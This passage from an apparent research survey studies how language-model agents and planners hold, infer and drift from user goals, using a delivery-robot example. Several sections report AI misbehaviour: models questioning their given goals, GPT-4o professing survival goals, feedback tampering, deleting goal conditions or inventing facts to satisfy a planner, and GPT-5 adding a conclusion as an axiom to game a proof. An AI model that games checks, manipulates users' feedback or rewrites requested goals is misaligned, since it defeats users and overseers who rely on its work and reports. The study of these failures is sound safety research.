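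This feedback helped in 120 trials with a robot in an office kitchen. The version with reports on both success and visible objects completed 60.4% of its tasks, compared with 30.8% for SayCan, an earlier system whose language model received no such reports. The difference was largest when people deliberately made the robot's actions fail. However, people supplied the object descriptions, and the model sometimes ignored the feedback and tried to use objects that were not there.

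In a simulated version with blocks and bowls, the model first wrote out the goal as a list of conditions, such as each block being in the bowl of the same colour. After every action, a program reported which conditions were met. This raised success on the matching-colours task from 56% to 82%. But the program checked the model's own list, so if the model had misread the instruction, the feedback would have confirmed the mistake.

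People could also change the goal while the robot was working. In one case a person gave it a new task and later told it to "finish the previous task", and the model switched correctly both times. When someone said "please stop", it ended the task, although none of its examples showed how to respond. Huang and colleagues caution that such abilities were inconsistent. This flexibility is an advantage of keeping the goal in language, because a formal system would need a rule for each kind of interruption. However, it also means that any sentence that reaches the prompt can change the goal, whoever wrote it.

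In the best-known example, a user asked a robot to put any two blocks in a purple bowl. The robot tried to lift a purple block that the researchers had made too heavy for it. After a hint about the weight, the model proposed to "find a lighter block" and completed the task. Huang and colleagues describe this as proposing an alternative goal when the first becomes infeasible, but the model had changed only a sub-goal it had chosen itself, since any two blocks would satisfy the request. The examples in its prompt were similar. In one, the robot was asked for a fruit and looked for an orange, but brought an apple it saw instead.

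### When a substitute goal is drift

If the request had been for one particular block, a lighter one would not have satisfied it. The same distinction applies when a trolley blocks the corridor for the delivery robot.

| What the robot does | Effect on the request | Help or drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a different route that avoids door A | The user gets everything requested | Help |
| Asks someone to move the trolley | The user gets everything requested, but later | Help, unless the parcel is urgent |
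| Offers to leave the parcel at reception | The request stands until the user answers | Help |
| Leaves it at reception and reports success | The parcel is in the wrong place | Drift |
| Unlocks door A and delivers the parcel | The door is no longer locked | Drift, unless the user would have wanted it |

In the last and hardest case, the parcel contains medicine for someone who has collapsed in room B. Almost any user would want the robot to go through door A. A formal core that reported "no plan exists" would be following its rules, but the person would not get the medicine. A language model with access to the whole conversation could recognise the emergency.

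This is risky because the model then decides both what the user's purpose was and whether breaking the condition serves it, and its explanation may sound just as reasonable when it gets either wrong. The obvious safeguard is to ask the user when there is time, and one version of Inner Monologue let the model ask a question after any step. Asking first is especially important for the delivery robot because it cannot lock the door again.

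### A model that reasons about its own goals

A language model must be able to reason about goals to work out why a user wants a door locked. Some alignment researchers expect that a sufficiently capable model will apply this ability to its own goals and conclude that they differ from the ones it was given.

The argument is that developers train such models to complete long tasks, which requires checking what each sub-goal is for and whether it still makes sense. Nothing clearly stops a model from checking the user's top-level instruction in the same way. It follows that instruction because training gave it a tendency to do so, but neither people nor the model can specify exactly what that tendency is. Its goal might be to obey this user, to be helpful in general, or to do something else that merely looked the same in training. A model that misunderstands its own goal is likely to fail at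 it, so it has a practical reason to investigate what that goal is. If it also has a memory, one surprising conclusion could affect everything it does afterwards.

The theorems about agents that preserve their utility functions offer little reassurance here, because they assume the agent has a definite utility function, and this argument concerns a model that is uncertain about its goal.

One reply is that reasoning about a goal is different from changing it. People can question why they get thirsty, but they can't decide to stop being thirsty. Developers train models heavily to follow instructions, so this tendency may be just as hard to argue away. But a hunger striker stays hungry and still acts on a goal adopted through reasoning. A model might likewise keep its trained tendencies and still act on a different conclusion.

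Others point out that a model which switches goals during training fails the task, so training should discourage switching. This pressure may be weak, because once a model rarely switches goals in training, there is little left to correct, and new situations could still prompt it to reconsider its goal. Training also rewards models for reinterpreting instructions sensibly, which is hard to distinguish from reinterpreting them too freely. Developers could also monitor the model's written reasoning, but that works only while the reasoning stays readable and honest.

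There is little direct evidence either way. In long conversations in 2025, some versions of GPT-4o began to profess goals such as their own survival, but users' suggestions probably contributed heavily. What a model professes in conversation may also differ from what it would do as an agent. The argument therefore describes a possible way for goals to drift but does not show how likely it is. It applies most strongly to the second view, because that view relies on the model's freedom to interpret its instructions.

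### Belief-desire-intention agents in ordinary language

It is possible to keep the contents in ordinary language while giving the model much less freedom. Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024), in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, did this with NatBDI, which has the structure of a belief-desire-intention agent but stores its beliefs and plans as English sentences. A plan for the delivery robot might read:

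```
IF your task is to deliver the parcel to room B
CONSIDERING you are in the store room
    AND the corridor is clear
THEN:
go to the corridor,
go to room B
```

A small language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compares each of a plan's conditions with each of the agent's beliefs. The plan applies if every condition follows from at least one belief. If no plan applies or the chosen plan fails, the agent falls back on a policy it learned by trial and error.

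Ichida and colleagues tested NatBDI on two tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science. On the harder one, melting a substance, the learned policy alone scored 0.03 out of 1. Adding 4 plans raised the score to 0.14, and 13 plans raised it to 0.67. On the easier task of finding a non-living object, the score rose from 0.66 to 0.98 with 30 plans. The experiment did not include the same plans in a formal language, so it is stronger evidence that good plans help than that writing them in English does.

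Because the plans are in English, people who cannot program can write and check them. The agent also keeps the original wording of what it observed. If it reads that a trolley is in the corridor with room to pass, it adds that sentence to its beliefs unchanged, whereas a formalizer might have wrongly recorded that the corridor was closed. But the small model still has to decide whether the sentence means that the corridor is clear, and if it decides wrongly, the agent chooses the wrong plan. On the melting task, the score with all 13 plans fell from 0.67 to 0.23 when a much smaller model made these judgements. Larger current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

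The simple matching rule cannot combine two beliefs to establish one condition, and it treats anything it fails to establish as false. NatBDI also replaces all its beliefs with the latest observation at every step. This suits ScienceWorld, which describes the full current state each time, but a delivery robot that did this would lose its beliefs about the trolley as soon as it turned away.

NatBDI does protect its goal, however. The task description comes from outside, and the model that compares sentences can output only yes or no, so it cannot rewrite the task. A goal can therefore be written in ordinary language without the language model being able to change it.

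Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, in *Let Me Talk to You!*, combine language models and formal agents in the opposite way. Their system, ChatBDI, adds a language model to agents written in Jason, a programming platform for belief-desire-intention agents, so that the agents can understand and write messages in ordinary language. Existing agents can keep their formal beliefs and plans when ChatBDI is added, but every message must be translated and may lose part of its meaning.

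## The view that language should count as evidence about the goal

Suppose a trolley blocks the corridor and the user tells the delivery robot to "just get it there". The user may have stopped caring about door A, or may not have thought about how the robot will get past the trolley. A system that rewrites its goal after each remark has to pick one reading, and if it picks the first, it deletes `(locked door-a)`. On the third view, the formal agent keeps both readings and assigns each a probability, and the remark changes only those probabilities.

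This view is based on the assistance game, a model in which a person and a machine work towards the same goal but only the person knows what it is. Ideally, the machine's plans would account for everything it might still learn about the goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that this takes too much computation to do while helping someone, and gives exact solutions only for problems where one step can settle the uncertainty. Practical systems use approximations.

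On this view, the stored goal is a probability distribution, so goal drift is a kind of belief drift. It happens when the probabilities move further than the user's words and actions justify.

### How CLIPS infers a goal

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant of this kind called CLIPS. One test setting is a grid with coloured keys, locked doors and four gems. A person who wants one of the gems takes a few steps and says, for example, "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. The assistant has to work out which key would help.

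CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both of them, follows it, and sometimes mentions part of it aloud. It then reasons backwards from what the person does and says:

1. Every goal on a fixed list starts with the same probability. This is the prior.
2. For each goal, a planner estimates the cost of reaching it after each possible action. CLIPS assumes that people usually choose cheaper actions, so an action that makes sense only for the yellow gem is evidence for the yellow gem.
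3. The planner also lists short commands the person might give under each plan, made up of actions worth mentioning, such as unlocking a door. A language model estimates how likely the person's exact words would be as a way of expressing each command. Adding these up, weighted by how likely each command is, gives the likelihood of the instruction.
4. Multiplying the prior by the likelihoods and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, the updated probability of each goal.

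In symbols, with g for a goal, π_g for the joint plan to reach it, and s_t, a_t and u_t for the state, the person's action and the person's words at step t:

```
P(g | words, actions) ∝ P(g) × Π_t P(u_t | s_t, π_g) × P(a_t | s_t, π_g)
```

The formula deliberately leaves out the assistant's own actions. If CLIPS counted them as evidence, an assistant that had not yet moved might infer that the person wanted a gem that required no help. Treating one's own actions as evidence about the world is an error called self-delusion.

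The assistant then takes the action with the lowest expected cost:

```
a* = argmin_a Σ_g P(g | words, actions) × Q_g(s, a)
```

Q_g(s, a) is the estimated cost of reaching goal g if the assistant takes action a in state s. The assistant can therefore be useful before it knows the goal. In one puzzle with two red doors, the person asked the assistant to unlock a red door. It chose the one that led to both the blue and the green gem, because that would help with either goal.

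In this design, the language model scores sentences but never writes a goal, so a bad score can shift the probabilities but cannot add or delete a goal.

### Tests of CLIPS

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 gem puzzles and on 25 household tasks, such as setting a table, in the VirtualHome simulator. They compared it with versions that used only the person's words or only their actions, and with assistants that followed the instruction literally. They also gave the gem puzzles to 100 people and to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

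| Method | Probability given to the true goal, gems | Probability given to the true goal, household | Plan length relative to CLIPS, gems | Plan length relative to CLIPS, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Literal instruction | – | – | 1.54 to 1.55 | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – | – | – |
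| People | 0.67 | – | – | – |

A perfect score was impossible because some puzzles did not contain enough information to identify the goal. CLIPS's probabilities had a correlation of 0.93 with people's average judgements. GPT-4V is an old model, so its score is weak evidence about current models. The gap between CLIPS and the words-only version is more informative because both used the same language model.

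The tests favoured CLIPS in some respects, since the true goal was always on a list of at most 12 and a simulated person carried out the rest of each task. CLIPS stopped updating its beliefs once it started to help, so the results don't show whether its probabilities would stay accurate through a long exchange. It also couldn't ask questions, because its rule for choosing actions gives no value to learning more.

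### Goals from open-ended dialogue

Few users have a goal that a designer has listed in advance. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, GOOD, that keeps a list of candidate goals in ordinary language and updates it during the conversation.

For each candidate goal, GOOD prompts a language model to role-play a user who wants that goal, and uses the probability the model assigns to the user's actual words as the likelihood. If the candidates are cocoa and noodles and the user says "I'd like something sweet", those words are more probable from someone who wants cocoa. GOOD then uses Bayes' rule to turn these likelihoods into probabilities for the goals.

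Ma and colleagues tested GOOD as a grocery shopper and as a household robot in simulation, with a language model playing the user in both. GOOD clearly did better than a version in which a language model picked the most likely goal from the list. Its advantage was less clear over a version that kept no goals and acted on the whole conversation. Language-model judges preferred GOOD's shopping, but human judges saw no significant difference, and neither group saw one in the robot tasks. The results give some support for letting the language model hold the goal, though neither test measured drift.

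GOOD uses only what people say. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) adds what people do. Its robot, BALI, helps a cook whose recipe it does not know, and asks a question when it is uncertain enough to justify interrupting. In 967 simulated sessions, GOOD made an average of 13.4 mistakes, while BALI made 4.9 without asking questions. But they named the right recipe about equally often, at 57% and 58% of steps. When BALI could ask questions, it asked about two per session and named the right recipe at 75% of steps, using the same small language model. Asking therefore helped identify the goal more than watching did, which is encouraging for the delivery robot, since one question about door A could settle the matter.

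### Counting the same instruction twice

Suppose the delivery robot considers two goals equally likely, at 0.5 each. Under the first, the user wants the parcel delivered and doesn't mind about door A. Under the second, the door must stay locked. The user says "just get it there", which is four times as likely under the first goal. Bayes' rule gives

```
P(first goal | instruction) = (4 × 0.5) / (4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.8
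```

The language model then writes a summary for the robot's memory: "The user wants the parcel delivered as soon as possible." If the robot treats this as a new remark with the same likelihoods, the probability rises to 0.94. A second summary raises it to 0.98, although the user has spoken only once.

The error can change what the robot does. For example, going through door A might carry a penalty of 1 if the user doesn't mind and 20 if the user does, while waiting for someone to move the trolley carries a penalty of 3 in either case.

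| What the robot has counted | Probability of the first goal | Expected cost of using door A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 10.5 | Wait |
| The instruction | 0.80 | 4.8 | Wait |
| The instruction and one summary | 0.94 | 2.1 | Unlock the door |
| The instruction and two summaries | 0.98 | 1.3 | Unlock the door |

Double counting also weakens later corrections. If the user now makes a remark that is four times as likely under the second goal, the probability of the first goal should fall from 0.8 back to 0.5. For the robot that has counted two summaries, it falls only from 0.98 to 0.94, so the robot still unlocks the door.

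The mistake is in the likelihood of the summary, which should be conditioned on both the goal and the instruction the robot has already heard. Given that instruction, the model would have written much the same summary whichever goal the user had, so the likelihood ratio should be 1 and the probability should stay at 0.8.

A language model's summary of a user's words can be worse evidence about the goal than the words themselves. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) points out that what a model writes about new evidence may also depend on what it already believed, and that the usual update rule assumes it does not. A model that already leans towards one goal may write a summary that favours that goal more than the user's words did.

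BALI could count the same evidence twice. It condenses the user's preferences and actions into a one-sentence summary, then gives both the summary and the original preferences and actions to the language model that infers the goal. The user's answers to questions also reach the model both directly and through the summary. Ghose and colleagues included the summary to keep the robot from overreacting to single ambiguous actions, and they did not test whether it caused double counting.

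Other experiments show that some language models overcount repeated evidence. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models reports that only passed on an earlier observation and were labelled as such. After eight of these reports, the models' log-odds moved by about 1 on average, enough to change a probability of 0.8 to 0.92 or 0.60. The models had already been trained on the correct probabilities for single transcripts. Further training on pairs of transcripts with the same evidence cut the shift by about 90%.

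Stronger models can avoid double-counting evidence if they know where the reports came from. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports from two sources and told them exactly how much reports from the same source depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in nearly all of 2,976 cases. When reports from the same source were fully dependent, so that only the first added information, Claude Haiku 5.5 still gave three matching reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones.

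An instruction to count each source only once nearly eliminated Haiku's error in those cases. But when the reports were independent, the same instruction made Opus and Sol less accurate because they discarded real evidence. This matters for a robot with one user, who may repeat "just get it there" after hearing that the only way is through door A. The second remark is real evidence even though the same person said it. The robot needs to record which entries are the user's own words and which are summaries, because a rule based only on who spoke would not be enough.

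### Feedback tampering

The robot's wording also affects the user's reply. It could ask whether it may use door A, or say that the parcel will be hours late unless it does. More users would agree to the second, including some who want the door locked. If the robot judges its success by whatever goal it holds at the end, it has a reason to choose the wording that gets it the easier goal.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this feedback tampering. It can occur whenever an agent learns its goal from a person and can influence what that person tells it. In the paper's example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area, but its reward function mistakenly gives a point for each rock and takes one away for each diamond. The user corrects the reward function if the agent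 comes near. The agent can also change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself by stepping on the grid squares that set them. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will make both rocks and diamonds worth a point and then collect everything. An agent that protects its present goal, like those in the goal-preservation theorems, will avoid the user and collect rocks.

### Direct learning and counterfactual reward functions

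One remedy is direct learning, in which the agent treats what the user wants as a fixed but unknown fact and everything the user says as evidence about it. CLIPS works this way. Persuading the user to say something else doesn't change what the user wants, so the agent gains nothing from persuasion itself. In the grid, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user first and then collects diamonds.

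Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has only one possible reason to influence the user's feedback, which is to make it more informative. They make three assumptions:

- The feedback affects the world only through what the agent does with it.
- What the user wants has no direct influence on what happens in the world.
- The agent's reward depends on the state of the world and the user's true wishes, and the feedback itself earns nothing.

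The first two could easily fail in an office. A colleague might overhear the user's reply and open door A, or a user who cares about the door might lock it.

Direct learning also needs the right likelihoods. If nearly every user agrees when the robot says the parcel will be hours late, agreement is almost equally likely under both goals, and the robot's probability should stay close to 0.5. If the robot instead uses the ratio of 4 that would suit a neutral question, its probability will rise to 0.8 because of its own wording. The agent cannot learn the correct ratio from experience because it never observes the user's true goal, so its designers have to supply the ratio. When a language model generates the question, the core also needs a record of the exact wording the user heard.

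Even with good likelihoods, an agent that wants more informative feedback might pester or interrogate the user. It might also ignore a genuine correction that it wrongly judges uninformative.

A counterfactual reward function removes the need to specify likelihoods. The agent predicts what goal the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as asking a neutral question and waiting, and then pursues that goal in the real world. The agent gains nothing by pressuring the real user, because pressure does not change what the user would have said in the imagined case. This approach needs assumptions similar to those of direct learning. The agent must also be able to learn how the user responds to its behaviour, and the user must respond in the same way in the real and imagined cases.

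It can also make the agent disregard sensible instructions. If the harmless policy is to wait in the store room, the user in the imagined case never sees the robot stuck behind the trolley, and so never tells it to use door A. The real user may give that instruction, but the robot would have no reason to follow it. Everitt and colleagues suggest safeguarding both remedies by designing the agent not to resist changes to how it learns. People could then switch it to following its latest instructions if the learning went wrong.

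These results are theoretical. GOOD's tests used simulated users with fixed preferences, and Ma and colleagues leave to future work the possibility that an agent might persuade its user.

### Objection: the likelihoods are invented

In GOOD, a language model guesses how likely users with different goals are to say something. It might guess, for example, that "just get it there" is four times as likely from a user who doesn't mind about the door. These figures aren't measured, and applying Bayes' rule to them makes the result look more precise than it is. The guesses also sometimes don't help identify the goal. In a Blocksworld example from *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a model saw an agent pick up one block and gave every candidate goal the same likelihood because it judged that one action was too little to tell them apart.

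This objection would still hold if language models applied Bayes' rule accurately. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models broke the rule when they had to answer at once but came close to the exact result on simpler problems when they could reason first. On harder problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to run code. However, in the tests with an external correct answer, the prompt supplied the information needed to work out the likelihoods, whereas a delivery robot has no such information about its user.

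A better reply is that the likelihoods often only need to be roughly right. With the costs above, the robot should wait as long as the probability of the first goal is below about 0.89. Starting from 0.5, any likelihood ratio below 8.5 leads to the same choice as a ratio of 4. The designer can calculate this limit in advance and have the robot ask the user whenever the estimated ratio is close to it.

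Designers can also give the language model a narrower task. In CLIPS, a planner works out how likely each action is, and the model judges only the wording. CLIPS closely matches human judgements, which suggests that this division of labour can work, at least in small puzzles. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) has the model predict what a person would do under each goal and then compare the predictions with what the person did. People can check a list of predicted actions more easily than a bare number. A model that interprets the conversation directly also has to guess how people talk, but nobody can inspect its estimates.

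### Objection: the true goal may not be on the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the list, even if none of them is right. Suppose the list has two goals with equal priors, but the user only wants the parcel out of the store room and would be happy for the robot to leave it at reception. The user says "just get it out of there", which might have a probability of 0.004 under the first goal and 0.001 under the second. Both goals explain the words poorly, but the first still gets a posterior of 0.8.

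GOOD deals with this by adding an "Unspecified Goal", for which the language model plays a person without any stated goal. If such a person would make the remark with probability 0.02, and all three possibilities start out equally likely, the unspecified goal ends up with a probability of 0.8 and the first goal with only 0.16. GOOD then asks a language model to propose new goals, and takes no action if the unspecified goal is still the most likely. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions, adding this option reduced the accuracy of GOOD's inference only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.2%. The option therefore does little harm when the right answer is on the list, but the test didn't measure how reliably it detects a missing one.

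With the same small language model and questions allowed, BALI made 4.1 mistakes per session when it had to generate the recipes itself and 1.6 when it was given the full list.

Letting a language model change the list of candidate goals also gives the model back some control over the goal. GOOD removes a goal from the list if a language model labels it irrelevant or if it has been the least likely for several rounds. After that, nothing the user says can raise the goal's probability unless the model proposes it again. If the model removes the goal in which door A must stay locked, the effect is much the same as deleting `(locked door-a)` from a PDDL file. The core can prevent this by keeping unlikely goals on the list at a low probability and applying the same evidence rules to changes in the list as to other changes of belief.

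## Whether planner feedback changes the goal that was asked for

A planner checks only the formal problem it receives, so a language model told to repair a failure can succeed by changing what the user asked for. For example, if a trolley really does block the corridor, deleting `(locked door-a)` is enough for the planner to return a route through door A.

### Why the pressure runs one way

Any plan that delivers the parcel and leaves door A locked also meets a goal that only requires delivering the parcel. Deleting a goal condition can therefore make an unsolvable problem solvable, but it can't make a solvable problem unsolvable. The same is true of adding an action, since the planner doesn't have to use it. When a mistake makes the problem impossible, such as a missing fact about the corridor, the planner returns an error message that leads to a repair. It returns no error when a mistake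 makes the problem too easy, such as a missing goal condition, because it still finds a plan.

A commit gate on the goal does not remove this pressure if the model can still edit the domain file. The model could add an action that the robot does not have:

```
(:action lock
   :parameters (?d - door)
   :precondition (not (locked ?d))
   :effect (locked ?d))
```

The planner would then have the robot unlock door A, carry the parcel through and lock the door behind it. Both goal conditions are still in the file, and the plan is valid for the problem as written. But the real robot cannot perform the last step, so the door stays unlocked. This can happen in PDDLego+, where the model rewrites both the domain and problem files, but not in LLM+P, where a human expert writes the domain file.

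The model can also add a fact. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* gives a harmless example, in which a delivery problem lacks a connection between two locations and the repair adds it. For the delivery robot, the same kind of edit could declare the corridor open while the trolley is still in it. The planner's message is the same in both cases, so the model can tell whether it is correcting an omission or inventing a fact only by checking the original description or observation.

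That system's repair loop stops once the problem is executable or the model runs out of attempts. With the small model Qwen3-8B, repair raised the share of well-formed problems that the planner could solve from 77.2% to 78.9%, while the overlap between the generated facts and those in the reference problem fell from 81.2% to 80.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, both figures rose slightly. These changes are small, so they are only weak evidence about whether repair changes the goal that was asked for.

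### Training on solver success

The pressure should be stronger when solver success is the reward in training, because the model then learns whatever habits lead to a plan. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to write domain and problem files without any human-written PDDL to learn from. One model plays three roles:

- The actor reads the task in English and writes both files.
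- The judge gives the result a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score towards 1 if the planner finds a plan and towards 0 if it does not.
- The editor uses the planner's error messages to revise a failed attempt, up to five times.

The actor and editor receive these rewards:

```
actor:   b_first + 0.3 × judge's score
editor:  b_last  − 0.1 × number of repairs
```

Here b is 1 if the planner finds a plan within 60 seconds and 0 otherwise, for the first or last version of the files. Neither reward depends directly on what the English description meant.

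To measure faithfulness, Zhang and colleagues compared each solvable problem with a reference version that they kept out of training. Their checker required an equivalent goal (names could differ), the same structure of objects and types, and actions with the same preconditions and effects. It also replayed the plan under the reference rules. They measure semantic drift as the share of solvable problems that fail this check. The table gives averages over four planning domains.

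| System | Planner finds a plan | Plan found and problem faithful | Semantic drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P with GPT-4o | 35.5% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| LLM+P with Qwen2.5-7B, up to six attempts | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
| Prompted repair with Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 37.5% | 24.7% |
| Prompted repair with GPT-4o | 54.3% | 43.0% | 20.8% |
| Training on solver success alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Actor, judge and editor | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

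The clearest case of planner feedback changing what was asked for is training a model on solver success alone. The planner solved more of the trained model's translations than it did with LLM+P, but fewer of the translations were faithful. Among the unfaithful translations it solved, 38% weakened the goal and 25% altered the actions.

Prompted repair uses the same error messages without any training. Compared with six independent attempts by Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the share of faithful problems by 10.4 percentage points and the share of solvable but unfaithful ones by 4.6, so nearly a third of the additional solvable problems were unfaithful. The drift rate hardly changed, given an uncertainty of about three points in each figure, so the repairs were about as error-prone as the first drafts.

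It is less clear why the combination of actor, judge and editor had so little drift. The judge learns to predict whether the planner will succeed, so a perfect judge would give every solvable problem a score of 1, faithful or not, and add nothing to the planner's result. In practice, its average score was 0.76 for faithful problems and 0.48 for solvable but unfaithful ones. Unfaithful problems may look like the ones that fail, in which case the benefit comes from the judge's mistakes and might shrink as its predictions improve. The results for a version without the judge are also inconsistent, with one giving a faithful success rate of 13% in a Blocksworld domain with disguised names and another giving no successes there. The 6.4% figure is promising but needs replication.

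### Adding a critic to the repair loop

A more direct remedy is to have a language model compare each repaired problem with the request. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) built such a system, in which GPT-4.1 mini wrote problem files for a fixed domain. The system accepted a file only if it passed a parser, a check against the domain, a planner, a plan validator and a language-model critic. Otherwise the model received the criticisms and tried again, up to twice.

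Testing such a system requires a way to tell whether two PDDL problems mean the same thing. Planetarium, a benchmark that Max Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early solution. It represents each problem as a graph of objects and facts, fills in goal facts that the problem leaves implicit, and checks whether the graphs are equivalent. Someone has to program this check for each domain, so Rosa and colleagues could use it for only some of theirs. For the rest, they tested whether the generated file matched the reference apart from object names. This stricter test can reject a faithful problem that expresses the same task differently.

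Across 60 problems in three domains without Planetarium's check, repair produced one more acceptance (40.0% to 41.7%) but six fewer exact matches (66.7% to 56.7%). On Planetarium's own tasks, repair raised acceptance from 33% to 50% and equivalence from 18% to 27%. In problems that involved time or numerical quantities, acceptance rose from 35% to 50%, but none of the files matched its reference.

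The critic was unreliable. When Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with 13. It had accepted three unfaithful problems and rejected eight faithful ones. A false rejection sends a correct problem back for repair, which may explain why some matches disappeared. Further runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern of frequent acceptance and less reliable matching, so a stronger model does not remove the gap between the two.

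### Compiler feedback in Lean

The same difficulty arises when a language model translates mathematics into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's compiler checks that a statement is well formed, but it cannot check whether the statement matches the textbook. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how the compiler's messages affected GPT-5.2's translations of 227 university-level statements.

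| Statements out of 227 | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 54 | 203 |
| Compiled and faithful | 45 | 127 |
| Compiled but unfaithful | 9 | 76 |

Feedback nearly tripled the number of faithful statements, so removing it would be a poor way to prevent drift. But 37% of the compiled statements were unfaithful with feedback, compared with 17% without it, so compilation became a less reliable sign of faithfulness. Many statements that would have visibly failed to compile now compiled but were unfaithful, which a user could easily miss.

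A statement counted as faithful if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave it at least 9 out of 10. This test agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 54 of the 59 cases in a separate sample. It tends to be too strict. A version of the system with more tools produced 67 statements that compiled but failed the test, and human reviewers judged 13 of them faithful. The figure of 76 is therefore probably somewhat too high, but most of the gap is real.

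One error the reviewers confirmed concerned sets of square matrices. In the original statement, a nonempty set closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions of the Lean version but does not contain the identity, so the translated theorem is false. One of the three reviewers still gave the translation full marks.

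The system stopped as soon as Lean accepted a statement. Its prompt told the model to check the meaning too, but no program enforced this. With feedback on, 82.9% of runs that took one or two steps ended in a faithful statement, compared with 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements also need more steps, so this does not prove that the repairs caused the errors, but a long series of repairs is still a useful warning sign. Letting the model look up definitions in addition to getting feedback reduced compiled but unfaithful statements from 76 to 57, without reducing the number of faithful ones.

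Newer models need much less repair. In the Lean study, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools, and 94% and 96% of their first attempts compiled. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83% of the statements for each model. Two other language-model runs reviewed the 54 rejections more closely and classed only four as translation errors. This review had missed about one in six errors in an earlier comparison with human labels, and it did not cover the accepted statements. The results show that strong models translate well at the first attempt, but the study did not test what they do after an error message.

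Compiler feedback also gives the model less reason to change the goal than planner feedback does. Lean accepts a well-formed statement whether it is easy to prove, hard to prove or false, so making the theorem easier doesn't make Lean more likely to accept it. A planner can reject a well-formed goal because the robot cannot achieve it.

### Evidence that models rarely force a proof

A test that requires a proof as well as a translation is closer to the robot's situation. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The model had to write the premises as Lean axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and then prove the conclusion or its negation, or answer "uncertain" if it could prove neither. A model could cheat by making the conclusion an axiom. Kim and colleagues count an unfaithful translation as gaming,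 regardless of intent, if it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not.

When the models wrote the translation and proof together, the study found no systematic gaming, even when the prompt specified which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. With a specified answer, the models reported failure in 40 to 76% of runs, and 86 to 100% of the proofs they did produce were of the correct answer. Another model classified 124 of the wrong answers, 95 of them as based on faithful translations. The share of unfaithful translations was 35% with the hint and 16% without it, but these figures represent only 17 and 12 cases.

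The results changed when Kim and colleagues split the task into two calls. In the first, the model wrote the axioms and the theorem. In the second, it had to supply the proof without altering either. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, and in most of these it added the conclusion itself as an axiom. It was more likely to do so in runs that had needed several attempts. DeepSeek-R1 altered the axioms in only two runs, but it made mistakes in the first translation.

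In one problem, the premise said that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion said that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needed the unstated fact that Tokyo hosted those games. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not complete the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already said "the last Olympics", which made the proof trivial. A program can detect GPT-5's added axiom by comparing the two versions of the file. This comparison can't detect DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation because its file did not change between the two steps, and the model that checked for unfaithfulness also missed the error.

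For the delivery robot, this means that comparing each repaired goal with the stored one would reveal a deleted door condition, but not a condition that the first translation left out. It also shows that telling a model not to edit something is weaker than preventing the edit, since GPT-5 had to return the whole file and could change any of it. A formal core could have kept the axioms and accepted only a proof from the model.

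The problems whose correct answer was "uncertain" are the closest match to a robot with no permitted route. Each model attempted each of these 69 problems three times. GPT-5 produced a proof of a definite answer 13 times when it worked in one pass and 90 times when the task was split into two calls. DeepSeek-R1's total rose from 12 to 55. The instructions may explain much of the increase, because the one-pass prompt included an example of answering "uncertain", while the second call's main task was to supply a valid proof. A repair loop that requires only a solvable problem is more like the second call.

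The finding that gaming is rare therefore seems to depend on giving the model an acceptable way to fail. Kim and colleagues also warn that all their checks could have missed some unfaithful translations, so gaming may be more common than reported.

### Goals that PDDL cannot express

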